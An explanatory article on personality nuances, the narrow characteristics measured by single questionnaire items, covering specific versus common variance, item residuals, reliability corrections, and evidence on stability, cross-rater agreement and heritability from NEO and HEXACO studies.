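# Personality nuances: what single questionnaire items add to broad traits, in people and in language models

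## What is a personality nuance?

A personality nuance is a characteristic narrower than the traits that personality questionnaires usually report. Psychologists mostly describe people by five or six very broad traits, such as extraversion. To measure a trait, they ask people to rate how well each of a set of short statements describes them, then add up the ratings. Two people can get the same total with quite different answers. For a long time, most researchers used each statement only to help measure the broad trait and treated anything else that affected the answer as error. Since 2014, a group of psychologists including Robert McCrae and René Mõttus has argued that many single statements also measure real, narrower characteristics, which McCrae named nuances.

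### Items, facets and domains

Each statement in a questionnaire is an item. Items with similar content make up a facet, which is a fairly narrow trait, and several facets make up a domain, one of the five or six broadest traits. For example, neuroticism is the domain of emotional distress, and people high in it get upset easily and are prone to low moods. One of its facets is angry hostility. McCrae and Mõttus (2019), in *What personality scales measure*, point to two items within that facet, one about feeling bitter and resentful, the other about being hot-blooded and quick-tempered. Both describe an angry person, but someone who shouts and soon forgets the matter isn't much like someone who seethes quietly for a month, and the two can get the same facet score.

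*Personality traits below facets* (Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues, 2017) gives bitterness and touchiness as possible nuances of angry hostility. One branch of the hierarchy therefore runs from neuroticism to angry hostility to bitterness. On their account, a nuance can concern what triggers a feeling, as fear of heights does for anxiety, or the form the feeling takes, such as a nervous tic that appears whatever the person is anxious about.

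Most research uses the Big Five domains: neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The HEXACO model adds a sixth, honesty-humility. In *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, Lee and Ashton describe people low in this domain as using flattery to get their way, breaking rules for profit and having a strong sense of their own importance. The model also rearranges some of the other domains. Emotionality, its nearest counterpart to neuroticism, has facets for fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality but none for anger, and patience is a facet of agreeableness. A nuance's place in the hierarchy therefore depends partly on which model is used.

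Much of the evidence on nuances comes from three questionnaires and their close variants.

| Questionnaire | Domains | Facets | Items per facet | Items in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO-PI-R (Revised NEO Personality Inventory) | 5 | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| HEXACO-100 | 6 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| BFI-2 (Big Five Inventory-2) | 5 | 15 | 4 | 60 |

The NEO-PI-R has a slightly more readable successor, the NEO-PI-3. In the HEXACO-100, one of the 25 facets, altruism, belongs to no single domain. The BFI-2 is the newest of the three questionnaires; Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, gave it a hierarchy of facets while keeping it short. None of the developers set out to measure nuances. As Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022) point out in *The finer details?*, developers picked items for how well they capture the core of a domain or facet, so anything the items reveal about nuances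 is there despite how they were chosen.

### Correlation, variance and reliability

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together across people. It runs from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relation between the scores, and at 1 each score predicts the other perfectly. Variance measures how much people differ on a score. The squared correlation is the share of variance in one score that the other "explains". For example, if neuroticism correlates .40 with an outcome, it explains 16% of the variance in that outcome. "Explains" here means "predicts" and doesn't imply that one causes the other.

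Unlike most correlations, a reliability coefficient gives a proportion of variance without being squared. Suppose that everyone takes a test twice, and that each person's score consists of a part that stays constant across the two occasions plus random error. The errors on the two occasions are unrelated, so only the constant part makes the two sets of scores correlate. The correlation therefore equals the variance of the constant part divided by the total variance. A correlation of .80 between the two sittings means that 80% of the variance comes from the constant part and 20% from random error.

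Retest reliability is this correlation over a short gap, long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that they haven't really changed. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) had 416 participants fill in the HEXACO-100 twice, typically 13 days apart. The median retest reliability was .88 for domains, .81 for facets and .65 for single items, so single items are noisy but still useful. Some items are much less reliable. In *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy*, Condon and colleagues (2020) mention a BFI-2 item about feeling little sympathy for others, which had a retest correlation below .40 even after 15 minutes. They suspect that people find the item hard to interpret or can't tell how far it applies to them.

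Internal consistency needs only one sitting, which is the main reason why researchers report it so much more often. It concerns how strongly the items of a scale hang together, and the usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For k items that all have the same variance and correlate r with one another on average,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Eight items with an average correlation of .30 give an alpha of .77. A hundred items with an average correlation of just .05 give .84, even though any two of them are almost unrelated. Henry and colleagues warn that any scale reaches a high alpha if it has enough items.

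### What goes into one answer

*Cross-rater agreement on common and specific variance of personality scales and items* (Mõttus, McCrae and colleagues, 2014) describes the classical view, in which an answer reflects only the trait and error. The items of a scale are then essentially exchangeable. Test writers varied the content of their items to cover the trait properly, and were seldom interested in the variety for its own sake. The psychologist Douglas Jackson saw items as samples from the range of situations and reactions in which a trait appears. Hans Eysenck's hierarchy, as Bay Path University's *Eysenck* lays it out, had specific responses and habitual responses below traits, and broad types above them. Jackson or Eysenck would have seen a habit of slamming doors as a sign of a trait rather than a trait itself.

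The nuance view splits the variance of an item into three:

item variance = common variance + specific variance + error variance

For the item about bitterness, the common variance is what it shares with the other seven angry hostility items. Angry people of every kind tend to agree with it. The specific variance consists of reliable differences that the other seven items don't capture, because some people are consistently more or less bitter than their general level of anger would suggest. The rest is error, which comes from things like misreading a word or choosing arbitrarily between "agree" and "strongly agree".

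A reliable score can still be inaccurate. McCrae and Mõttus describe a 1988 study by Costa and McCrae in which people's scores on three broad traits correlated about .80 with their scores six years later, while self-ratings and spouse ratings correlated only about .55. They attribute the missing 25% to lasting bias that other raters don't share. For example, a husband may overrate his wife's patience year after year. Similarly, someone who misunderstands a word in a single item today will probably misunderstand it again in two weeks, and the resulting answer will look like specific variance.

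Suppose a facet has four items, each with a variance of 1, made up of .40 common, .25 specific and .35 error variance. When a researcher adds the items up, the common parts reinforce one another because they all reflect the same thing, so their variance in the sum is 4² × .40 = 6.4. The specific parts are unrelated to one another, so their variances add to 4 × .25 = 1.0. The errors add in the same way to 1.4, which brings the total to 8.8. Alpha captures only the common part, so it is 6.4 / 8.8, or .73. Retest reliability also captures the specific part, because people's particular leanings persist until the second occasion, so it is 7.4 / 8.8, or .84. The difference of .11 is the share of specific variance in the facet score.

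With sixteen such items instead of four, the variance of the total score grows to 112, of which 102.4 is common and 4 is specific. Specific variance drops to less than 4% of the total, even though it still makes up a quarter of each item's variance.

### How McCrae arrived at nuances

The idea of nuances began with a puzzling result. According to an old rule of testing, a scale's reliability limits its validity, so more reliable scales should generally do better when researchers check them against something outside the questionnaire. In 2011 McCrae and three colleagues tested this on the 30 facets of the NEO-PI-R. They compared each facet's internal consistency and retest reliability with three measures of validity: how well people kept their rank order over the years (rank-order stability), how far differences between people were associated with genetic differences (heritability), and how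 well self-ratings matched ratings by someone who knew the person (cross-rater agreement). Facets with higher retest reliability did better on all three, but internal consistency predicted none of them. Retest reliability was also nearly always higher than internal consistency, which suggests that the scales measured something stable beyond what their items shared.

McCrae's *A more nuanced view of reliability* (2015) offers specific variance as the explanation for the gap, because it adds to retest reliability but not to internal consistency. If specific variance were only lasting private quirks, like the misunderstood word, facets with a lot of it would have high retest reliability but no better cross-rater agreement, since an acquaintance doesn't share the quirk. Retest reliability would then be no better a predictor than internal consistency. Because it was a better predictor, at least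 part of the specific variance should be information about the person. McCrae could already cite evidence that other people can see this part. He said it was probably also stable and heritable, and later twin studies tested this directly.

This is an indirect argument from a pattern across 30 scales of one questionnaire. Henry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the 25 facets of the HEXACO-100, taking cross-rater agreement from an earlier study by Lee and Ashton. A facet's retest reliability correlated .69 with its cross-rater agreement, while its internal consistency, measured in the same sample as the retest, correlated −.07. The pattern was less clear when they took internal consistency from the student sample in which Lee and Ashton had measured agreement, because the correlation was then .52. Holding retest reliability constant reduced this correlation to .24, whereas holding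 internal consistency constant reduced the correlation between retest reliability and agreement only from .69 to .56. Retest reliability was still more strongly related to agreement, though 25 facets is a small number for calculating correlations.

The pattern also held for single items, with a correlation of .62 between retest reliability and cross-rater agreement. At least part of this correlation can be explained by how widely people's answers spread, since items with more spread had both higher retest reliability and higher agreement. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, there are few differences between people for a second sitting or a second rater to confirm.

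Retest reliability isn't always higher than internal consistency. In the HEXACO-100, the gap was widest for unconventionality, which had an alpha of .54 and a retest reliability of .78. But three facets had a higher alpha than retest reliability, and the difference was largest for sincerity, at .83 and .75. Passing states could be one reason, since a mood that affects all of a person's answers on one day raises internal consistency and is gone two weeks later. McCrae and Mõttus note that the BFI-2 didn't show the usual gap either. Its retest came after eight weeks, in students, and they think some of the students may really have changed in that time.

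### Two definitions

McCrae originally proposed that a nuance is a portion of variance. The bitterness nuance, for example, is the reliable variance left in answers to the bitterness item after general angry hostility is controlled for. Condon and colleagues instead define a nuance as a level of the trait hierarchy, the "lowest level" at which answers to items still have reliable specific variance. Under this definition, a nuance is a whole narrow trait, so the bitterness nuance includes what bitterness shares with other kinds of anger.

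Allik, Henry and de Vries (2026) write in *The effects of specific and common variance on test–retest and self-other correlations* that the narrow-trait definition came to replace the older one. They return to the older one, which they consider statistically sounder. The choice of definition changes what a finding means. If angry hostility is heritable, then bitterness as a narrow trait will be at least somewhat heritable too, because it is a kind of anger. It would be more informative to find that the part specific to bitterness is heritable. Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues in effect used both definitions. They treated the 240 items of the NEO-PI-R as nuances, but ran their main tests on item residuals, which are what remains of the item scores after the facet scores are statistically removed.

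Condon and colleagues' definition also allows several items to mark one nuance. Stewart and colleagues illustrate this with the four items of the BFI-2 trust facet. Three of them, about finding fault with others, having a forgiving nature and being suspicious of others' intentions, probably mark three different nuances. The fourth, about assuming the best of people, looks like the reverse of the suspicion item, so the two may mark the same nuance. This judgment is based on the wording. If answers to the fourth item turned out to have reliable variance that the suspicion item lacks, it would count as a fourth nuance. Condon and colleagues cite a case where researchers checked for such variance in the words "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" in an emotion questionnaire. Self-ratings on the three words had virtually no reliable specific variance, and most people in a separate sample judged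 them to mean essentially the same thing.

How much of an item's variance is specific also depends on the other items in the scale. Variance due to bitterness is specific when only one item asks about it, but becomes shared when three more bitterness items are added. More detailed questions can keep revealing finer distinctions until people stop giving reliably different answers. Condon and colleagues think there are at least thousands of nuances and don't expect anyone to complete the list. They recommend a broad sample of nuances that researchers keep extending. *The 100 Nuances of Personality*, a questionnaire project that largely followed their recommendations, ended up with 198 items.

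## How is an item's own information separated from the broad trait?

An answer to the bitterness item reflects general anger, bitterness in particular, and error. To estimate the item's own part, researchers predict each person's answer from the rest of the questionnaire and subtract the prediction from the actual answer. The difference is called the item residual. Most of the evidence that nuances are traits in their own right comes from item residuals, so the strength of that evidence depends on what the residuals contain.

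### The residual method

In their 2014 study, Mõttus, McCrae and colleagues had already made domains, facets and items statistically independent of one another. The procedure that later studies follow is the one Mõttus and colleagues used on German twins in 2017. For the bitterness item, they first work out a new angry hostility score from the other seven items of the facet. If the bitterness item stayed in the score, it would help to predict itself, and some of the information they are looking for would disappear. They then run a linear regression, which finds the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to people's actual answers:

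item = b₀ + b₁ × (own facet without the item) + b₂ × (second facet) + … + b₃₀ × (thirtieth facet) + residual

Suppose two people both answer 4 on the five-point scale. The first person's facet scores predict an answer of 2.6, so her residual is +1.4, and she is much more bitter than her other answers suggest. The second person's facet scores predict 4.2, so his residual is −0.2, and he is about as bitter as one would expect of someone so angry.

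The equation includes the other 29 facets because bitter people may also be gloomier or less trusting than average, and variance that the item shares with depression or trust isn't specific to bitterness either. The five domains don't need a separate step because domain scores are sums of facet scores. *Personality characteristics below facets* (Mõttus, Sinick and colleagues, 2019) repeated the procedure with the same questionnaire in six more countries. *Nuanced HEXACO* (Henry, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the HEXACO questionnaires, with 24 or 25 facets in the equation.

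The regression also removes some bias. McCrae and Mõttus estimate that 39% of the variance in a typical NEO facet score comes from raters' lasting biases, such as an overly generous view of someone's conscientiousness, and only 42% from true differences between people. Removing the facet scores largely removes biases that affect a whole facet or domain, but biases that affect a single item remain. One of these is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. It cancels out in a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-worded items, but not in a single item. When Mõttus and colleagues built an index of acquiescence for the German twins and controlled for it, the median heritability of the residuals fell only from .14 to .13.

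### How much of a residual is noise

Random error can't be predicted, so the regression leaves all of it in the residual. Mõttus and colleagues cite an estimate from McCrae's 2015 analysis that random error makes up 51% of the variance of a typical NEO item. Such an item can't correlate much above .50 with itself over time, even if people don't change at all. The residual is less reliable than the item because the regression removes common variance but no error. By McCrae's figures, about two-thirds of the residual's variance is error, so its observed stability should not exceed about .33. (This implies that roughly 25% of the item's variance is specific and 24% is common.) The median five-year correlation for residuals in the German twins' self-ratings was .34, about as high as these figures allow.

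HEXACO items seem to be less noisy. Henry and colleagues used data from the earlier 13-day retest to calculate a median retest reliability of .66 for raw items and .43 for residuals. Their standard deviations allow a rough check. The medians were .82 for raw items and .63 for residuals, so a residual keeps (.63 / .82)² = 59% of the item's variance. If 43% of that is reliable, specific variance makes up about 25% of the whole item, error makes up 34%, and the remaining 41% is common variance.

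The limit of .33 therefore applies to a typical NEO item under McCrae's estimates, not to residuals in general. Items also differ greatly in how much reliable information of their own they have. In the HEXACO-100, the retest reliability of residuals ranged from .15 to .71.

### Correcting for the noise

If only 43% of a residual's variance is reliable, two measurements of it will correlate about .43 when the underlying characteristic hasn't changed at all. The simplest correction divides the observed figure by this ceiling:

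corrected value = observed value / short-term retest reliability

For example, Henry and colleagues found a median two-year stability of .39 for residuals. Dividing this by .43 gives .91, but they report .94 because they corrected each item separately and then took the median. They apply the same division to heritability and cross-rater agreement. For agreement, this means assuming that acquaintances' ratings are as reliable as self-ratings.

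The corrected stability is accurate only if the divisor is. In the retest study by Henry and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the participants were native English speakers, and the others answered the English questionnaire somewhat less consistently. The two-year data came from Germans answering in German. If the Germans were more consistent than the retest sample, .43 is too low a divisor for them and the corrected stability is too high. The gap between the two sittings probably matters less. Henry and colleagues cite a study in which the median retest reliability of single items fell only from .70 to .63 as the gap grew from a day to four weeks.

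Dividing by too high a reliability makes the corrected heritability too low. For the NEO items, Mõttus and colleagues had to borrow a residual retest reliability of .50 from another questionnaire. That questionnaire had no facet scores, so they could remove only the five domains from its items, and the remaining facet variance probably raised the reliability. A residual heritability of .14 becomes .28 when divided by .50, but .33 when divided by .43.

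Retest reliability has a further drawback as a divisor, since it counts lasting bias as real. To get around this, Mõttus and colleagues used ratings by other people in the 2017 study:

corrected stability = r(self-rating at time 2, other's rating at time 1) / r(self-rating at time 1, other's rating at time 1)

A man's flattering view of himself raises the correlation between his own two ratings, but not the correlation between his rating and his wife's. Disagreement between raters and random error lower both correlations in the formula by about the same proportion. Real change lowers only the numerator, so the ratio shows how stable the part of the characteristic that both raters can see is. For most residuals, that part is a small share of the variance. The calculation assumes that biases stay constant and that informants are equally well placed to judge on both occasions. In the German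 twin study, the informants weren't always the same people both times.

In *Nuanced HEXACO*, the median correlations for residuals were .15 across two years and .17 at the same time. Henry and colleagues divided the two-year correlation by the same-time correlation for each of the 60 items. The median ratio was .83, with 18 items above 1 and one at −.66.

Sampling error in the two correlations can push an estimate of stability above 1, even though true stability can't exceed 1. The HEXACO calculation used 449 people, and in a sample of that size a true correlation of .17 can easily come out anywhere between .08 and .26. If the two true values are .15 and .17, the corrected stability should be .88, but if chance lowers the same-time correlation from .17 to .12, it becomes 1.25. When true stability is close to 1, many estimates will land above 1 by chance. The small divisor makes this worse,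 because an error of .05 is a much larger fraction of .17 than of .60.

A corrected value for the bitterness item on its own is therefore almost useless. Researchers report medians because errors in both directions largely balance out across many items. Mõttus and colleagues also applied a version of this correction to heritability, comparing one twin's self-rating with ratings of the other twin. Even after they set impossible values to 0 or 1, the middle half of the residual estimates ranged from .00 to 1.00. They describe the corrected figures as ideal values that researchers might approach if many observers rated each nuance on many items.

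### What else gets into a residual

Facet scores contain error too. Controlling for a noisy measure of angry hostility doesn't remove all the angry hostility from an item, so some of the broad trait remains in the residual. That amount is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose a facet has eight items with no specific variance, and each item has a loading of .6, meaning it correlates .6 with the underlying facet. Each item's variance is then .6² = .36 facet variance and .64 error. The sum of the other seven items has a variance of 7² × .36 + 7 × .64 = 22.12, of which 17.64, or 80%, is facet variance. The covariance between the item and this sum is 7 × .36 = 2.52, so the weight from regressing the item on the sum is 2.52 / 22.12 = .114.

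Subtracting .114 times the sum reduces the item's loading on the facet from .6 to .6 − .114 × 7 × .6, or about .12. The facet variance left in the residual is .12², or about .015, which is about 2% of the residual's total variance of .713. If the facet doesn't change between two sittings and the errors are unrelated, the residuals will correlate about .02. Actual residuals have much higher retest correlations, so this kind of leftover variance can't explain those correlations.

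The calculation assumes a single facet, equal loadings, independent errors and a straight-line relation between facet and item. Many items have lopsided answers, and if only very angry people agree with a statement, its residual would contain some facet variance even if the facet score were perfect. When loadings are equal, leftover facet variance never exceeds about 3% of an item's residual with eight items, 7% with four or 17% with two, whatever the size of the loadings. But if one of eight items loads .8 and the other seven load .5, it makes up about 10% of the stronger item's residual.

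The specific variance of the other items gets in too, because the regression subtracts those items with everything they contain. A man who is extremely hot-tempered but not at all bitter will have a high predicted bitterness score, so his bitterness residual will be low partly because of his temper. Suppose now that each item's variance is .36 common, .25 specific and .39 error. The residual then has the following make-up, in rounded figures:

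| Items in the facet | Leftover facet variance | The item's own specific variance | Other items' specific variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 35% | 3% | 60% |
| 4 | 6% | 32% | 4% | 57% |
| 3 | 10% | 31% | 4% | 55% |
| 2 | 17% | 29% | 4% | 51% |

With four items per facet, as in the HEXACO-100, the reliable parts add up to about 43%, which happens to match the median that Henry and colleagues observed. About a quarter of this reliable variance is left over from the trait, compared with about an eighth for a NEO facet, which has eight items. These shares are rough guides, because real studies also remove the other facets, which should take out a little more of the leftover trait.

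If the item stayed in its own facet score, controlling for that score would remove all the facet variance when loadings are equal, but also nearly a quarter of the item's specific variance. The usual method, which leaves the item out of the facet score, can lose specific variance too. For example, the NEO impulsiveness facet has two items about overeating. When one is under study, the other stays in the facet score, so controlling for that score removes some of the nuance the two items share.

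Leftover facet variance matters most for the HEXACO-60, a short form of the HEXACO-100 with ten items per domain, so most facets have only two or three. The two-year stability of .39 came from this short form, but the divisor of .43 came from the HEXACO-100. According to the simple model, the retest reliability of a HEXACO-60 residual should be between .45 and .49. Dividing by those values gives a corrected stability of .80 to .87 instead of .91. The correction based on other people's ratings avoids this mismatch because both of its correlations came from the HEXACO-60. Its median of .83 is within the corrected range.

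Leftover facet variance may affect cross-rater agreement more, because that agreement is lower to begin with. The median agreement on residuals was .17 in the German HEXACO-60 sample but only .08 in a Canadian sample that took the HEXACO-100. People and their acquaintances agree on HEXACO facets at a little over .5 once random error is taken into account, so leftover facet variance could account for about .03 of the Canadian figure and between .05 and .09 of the German one. The Germans were also older, and some had two or three informants, which could help explain the difference. A Dutch sample with eight items per facet had a median of .11, so facet length isn't the whole explanation. For the NEO items, where the median agreement on residuals was .12, the same calculation gives only about .01.

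### The critics' case

In *Elusive specific variance*, Allik, Realo and de Vries (2024) describe the effect of specific variance on the accuracy of personality judgments as "marginal". According to Henry and colleagues, Allik and colleagues object that residuals may still contain a substantial amount of true trait variance. Four or eight items can't cover all of a trait like angry hostility. If the bitterness item picks up a part of the trait that the other seven miss, the regression will leave that part in the residual.

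The 2% in the worked example can't be used to answer this objection, because the example assumes that all eight items measure exactly the same facet. Henry and colleagues reply that they removed all the facets in the questionnaire, not just the item's own, which should take out much more of the true trait. This helps if another facet captures the missing part of anger, but not if no other item does. In that case, though, the two sides are partly disagreeing about words, because a part of anger that one item captures and 239 others miss is very close to what McCrae meant by a nuance. Henry and colleagues also point out that single items usually predict life outcomes better than facets or domains do, evidence that doesn't involve residuals.

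The critics have studied nuances themselves. Allik and Realo co-authored the 2014 study that found cross-rater agreement on items' specific variance, and de Vries co-authored *Nuanced HEXACO*. In 2026, Allik and de Vries returned to the subject with Sam Henry, the first author of *Nuanced HEXACO*. They discussed the shortcomings of residuals, then worked from the older definition of nuances. They found nearly twice as much common as specific variance in facet scales and up to nine times as much in domains. But specific variance had much more influence than common variance on how strongly scales correlated with a retest and with other people's ratings.

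These ratios, including "nearly double" for facet scales, depend on whether random error is counted with specific variance. Allik and colleagues base the domain comparison on Cronbach's alpha. An alpha of .90 means that 90% of a score's variance is common, nine times the remaining 10%, and an alpha of .65 gives a ratio of nearly two to one. But the remainder includes random error as well as specific variance. Subtracting alpha from retest reliability, as McCrae did, gives .81 − .77 = .04 for specific variance in the median HEXACO-100 facet, which raises the ratio to about nineteen to one.

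Specific variance has more influence than common variance on how facets differ in retest correlation, even though it is the smaller part of facet scores. This may be because facets differ more in how much specific variance they have. Test developers choose items for their common variance, so every facet scale has plenty of it, and it may do little to explain why one facet has a higher retest correlation than another.

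Latent-variable models treat the trait and each item's departure from it as unobserved variables, and use repeated measurements to separate both from error. This avoids subtracting one noisy score from another. *Studying item-effect variables and their correlation patterns with multi-construct multi-state models* links these item effects to nuances, but also says they may have other causes, such as people understanding an item differently. Distinguishing nuances from these other causes still requires a second rater.

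The objections do little to weaken the case that specific variance exists. Allik and colleagues themselves call it "a fundamental unit of personality and its assessment". Mõttus and colleagues also compared their German residuals with McCrae's results from American and international data, which he obtained without regression by subtracting alpha from retest reliability. Facets with larger differences tended to have item residuals that were more stable, more heritable and more visible to others. The amount of specific variance in any given residual is much less certain, especially in the HEXACO-60, where, under the simple model, an estimated 30% to 40% of a residual's reliable variance comes from the facet or from other items.

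## Are nuances stable, visible to others and heritable?

A residual can be reliable without reflecting a trait. A woman might agree with the bitterness item more strongly than her other answers predict, and do so again two weeks later. She may be unusually bitter, but she may also be having a bad month or reading the word "bitter" in her own way. Researchers have tested whether residuals persist for years, whether acquaintances notice the same differences, and whether genetically similar people have similar residuals. The typical residual passes all three tests, but the observed correlations are small, and the larger figures that researchers often quote depend on corrections for measurement error.

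### Why these properties matter

Psychologists usually define a trait as an enduring pattern of thought, feeling and behavior that more than one observer can detect. Five-Factor Theory, which McCrae developed with Paul Costa, adds that traits have a biological basis. In their 2017 study of German twins, Mõttus and colleagues tested whether nuances meet these criteria.

A nuance needs both agreement between raters and stability over several years. Agreement is evidence against private quirks, but raters can also agree about something temporary. Mõttus and colleagues give the example of an active person with a recent injury. For a few weeks, both that person and a friend may deny that the person acts forcefully and energetically. Stability over several years is evidence against such temporary states, but it can't exclude lasting biases.

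Heritability is a more debatable test. It addresses whether nuances are just learned habits, so that genes might affect how angry someone gets, while experience determines whether the person shouts or broods. If the part of an item that is specific to brooding is heritable, learning can't be the whole explanation. But heritability doesn't prove that something is a personality trait, because ways of filling in questionnaires are heritable too. In the German twins, acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, had a heritability of .39. Something could also be a trait without being heritable, since Five-Factor Theory allows for other biological causes, such as disease or drugs.

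Whole items partly measure facets that pass these tests, so the results for residuals matter most.

To estimate heritability, researchers compare identical twins, who have nearly the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are the likely reason. In the simplest version of the method,

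heritability = 2 × (r of identical twins − r of fraternal twins)

shared environment = 2 × r of fraternal twins − r of identical twins

If identical twins correlate .30 on an item and fraternal twins .15, heritability is .30 and the shared environment, such as the family home, contributes nothing. The remaining .70 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Its estimates are also less precise than ordinary correlations, because they depend on the difference between two correlations.

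### The studies and their results

The evidence comes mainly from four studies. In 2014, Mõttus and colleagues used data from 2,658 Estonian adults who had filled in the NEO-PI-3. Each had also asked someone who knew them well, a partner in about half of cases, to describe them on the same questionnaire.

The German study of 2017 included 690 complete twin pairs, 432 identical and 258 fraternal. Informants also rated most of the twins. They were mainly friends and spouses, preferably people who didn't know the other twin. About five years later, 400 of the twins answered again.

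In 2019, Mõttus and colleagues repeated the tests on 6,287 people from six other countries: about 4,200 twins from Australia, Canada, Denmark and Japan, 709 Czechs with informant ratings, and 1,336 Americans who had taken the questionnaire twice, almost 15 years apart on average. They then pooled these results with the German ones.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Henry and colleagues extended the work to the HEXACO questionnaires, with 10,958 people from Canada, Croatia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It had large samples for agreement (5,978 people) and heritability (about 4,100 twin pairs), but only one sample for stability, 882 Germans who answered twice over two years.

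The table gives the median across items, except for Estonia, where the figures are means.

| Data | Property | Raw items | Residuals | Raw items, corrected | Residuals, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia (2014) | Agreement | .31 | .19 | – | – |
| Germany (2017) | Agreement | .28 | .12 | – | – |
| | Stability, 5 years | .53 | .34 | .89 | .77 |
| | Heritability, self-ratings | .26 | .14 | – | – |
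| | Heritability, informant ratings | .19 | .04 | – | – |
| | Heritability, across raters | – | – | .68 | .52 |
| Germany and six other countries (2019) | Agreement | .28 | .12 | .42 | .24 |
| | Stability, about 12 years | .41 | .24 | .62 | .48 |
| | Heritability | .28 | .14 | .42 | .28 |
| HEXACO (2024) | Agreement | .30 | .10 | .46 | .25 |
| | Stability, 2 years | .57 | .39 | .87 | .94 |
| | Heritability | .30 | .16 | .47 | .40 |

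The corrected German figures come from comparing ratings by different people. The other corrections divide by short-term retest reliability.

### How much other people see

Estonians' self-ratings and their informants' ratings correlated .19 on the average item residual, more than in the later studies. One reason is that Mõttus and colleagues removed only the item's own facet in 2014, so the residual could still contain variance from the other 29 facets. When they used a latent-variable model to separate domain, facet and item variance in the same data, the average correlation fell to .15. With all 30 facets removed, the German and Czech medians were .12 and .13.

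Agreement on broader traits is much higher, averaging .56 for domain scores and .49 for facet scores in Estonia. Random error explains some of the gap, because a domain score adds up 48 answers and a residual comes from one. It can't explain the whole gap, because the corrected agreement on HEXACO residuals is still only .25, compared with .46 for whole items. Henry and colleagues suggest that a typical item may be as heritable and as visible to others as the facet or domain it was meant to measure, and that this largely applies to its unique variance too. Their figures on visibility support this much better for whole items than for residuals.

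The residual correlations also make the specific part of an item look larger than it is. A HEXACO residual has only about 59% of the item's variance, so a residual agreement of .10 contributes roughly .10 × .59 = .06 to a raw agreement of .30. That is a fifth of the agreement, not the third you would get by dividing .10 by .30. Most of the agreement between someone's answer to an item and an acquaintance's rating therefore comes from broader traits. By the same rough calculation, the specific part makes up about 30% of the item's heritable variance and 40% of the variance that lasts for two years.

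Still, the specific part is real for nearly every item. After adjusting for the number of tests, Henry and colleagues found significant agreement on 98% of residuals, and the figure was 97% in the pooled NEO data. In the Estonian latent-variable model, 14 of the 240 items had residual correlations above .30, including items about loud music, scary films, ballet, unusual food, paying debts promptly and going to work when unwell.

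Mõttus and colleagues had nine judges rate how easily an outsider could assess each item. Raters agreed somewhat more on items judged easier to assess, with a correlation of .27 for raw items but only .15 for residuals and .12 in the latent-variable model. The spread of people's answers predicted agreement better, with correlations of .61 for raw items and .48 for residuals. Raters agreed less on items that sounded strongly good or bad, but this also mostly reflected the broad traits and hardly affected agreement on the item-specific part.

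### How long nuances last

Stability declines gradually as the interval grows. The median for residuals was .39 over two years in the HEXACO data, .34 over five years in the German twins and .23 over almost 15 years in the American sample. In the pooled NEO data, all 240 residuals were significantly stable, so they can't just reflect a passing mood or a bad month.

Informant ratings of the German twins were less stable, with a residual median of .15. That figure is hard to interpret because the twins sometimes had different informants on the two occasions, so it mixes change in the twins with disagreement between informants.

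The corrections raise all of these values, but the NEO results suggest that the specific part of an item (its residual) is less stable than the item as a whole. The corrected values are .77 for residuals and .89 for raw items over five years, and .48 and .62 over about twelve. The HEXACO values seem to show the opposite, at .94 for residuals and .87 for raw items, but the .94 is probably too high. When Henry and colleagues based the correction on ratings by other people, the values were .83 for residuals and .97 for raw items, which fits the NEO pattern.

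Nuances therefore last for years, but they do change over a lifetime. A corrected stability of .48 means that people who start one standard deviation above average on the specific part of an item will, on average, be about half a standard deviation above average twelve years later. Dividing by the HEXACO retest reliability of .43 instead of the borrowed .50 would raise the corrected stability to .56.

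These estimates come from only three samples, which differ in more than the length of the interval. The American sample was much older than the German ones, with an average age of 57, and 337 of the 400 German twins were women. Differences between the three medians may partly reflect who took part and which questionnaire they answered.

### How much is heritable

In the German twins' self-ratings, the median heritability of residuals was .14, about half that of raw items. To check that their method didn't create this result, Mõttus and colleagues shuffled the residuals among the participants and repeated the analysis. Three of the 240 shuffled residuals had significant heritability, compared with 116 of the real ones.

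The evidence from informant ratings is weaker, with a median of only .04. Only 20% of residuals were significantly heritable in informant ratings, and just 10% in both kinds of rating. Much of the heritability in self-ratings could therefore come from biases that twins share. If twins inherit a similar way of answering questions, their self-ratings will be more alike, but the friends who rate them have no such genetic connection. Acquiescence explains very little of the difference, but Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge that other biases, such as wanting to look good, could contribute.

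Noise alone would also make the heritability estimate from informant ratings low. Identical twins can't be more alike than one person is to himself, so ratings by two friends, each rating a different twin, shouldn't correlate more than two friends' ratings of the same person. Agreement between self-ratings and informant ratings was .12 for the typical residual. If friends agree with one another about equally well, the heritability in informant ratings can hardly exceed .12, even for a perfectly heritable nuance. The estimate of .04 is a third of that maximum. Most twins had more than one informant, and averaging their ratings raises the maximum somewhat, so the heritable share of what informants see may be a little lower than a third.

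Self-ratings are harder to explain in this way. Their heritable variance of .14 is slightly more than all the variance they share with informant ratings. Unless people judge their own nuances much better than their friends do, friends must be missing part of what is heritable in self-ratings. That part could be bias or a real feature of inner life that rarely shows. The corrected heritability of .52 avoids biases specific to one rater, but the estimates for individual items varied so much that the median is very uncertain.

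The later studies strengthen the case for heritability in self-ratings, but they don't settle this question because their new twin data contain no informant ratings. In the four new NEO twin samples, the median heritability of residuals was between .09 and .11 in each country, and .14 when Mõttus and colleagues analyzed all the twins together. The separate estimates may be lower because chance can push the estimated effect of shared environment above zero, which lowers the heritability estimate, while the model rules out the negative estimates that would offset this. The HEXACO twins had a median of .16. About seven in ten residuals were significantly heritable in both the pooled NEO and the HEXACO data.

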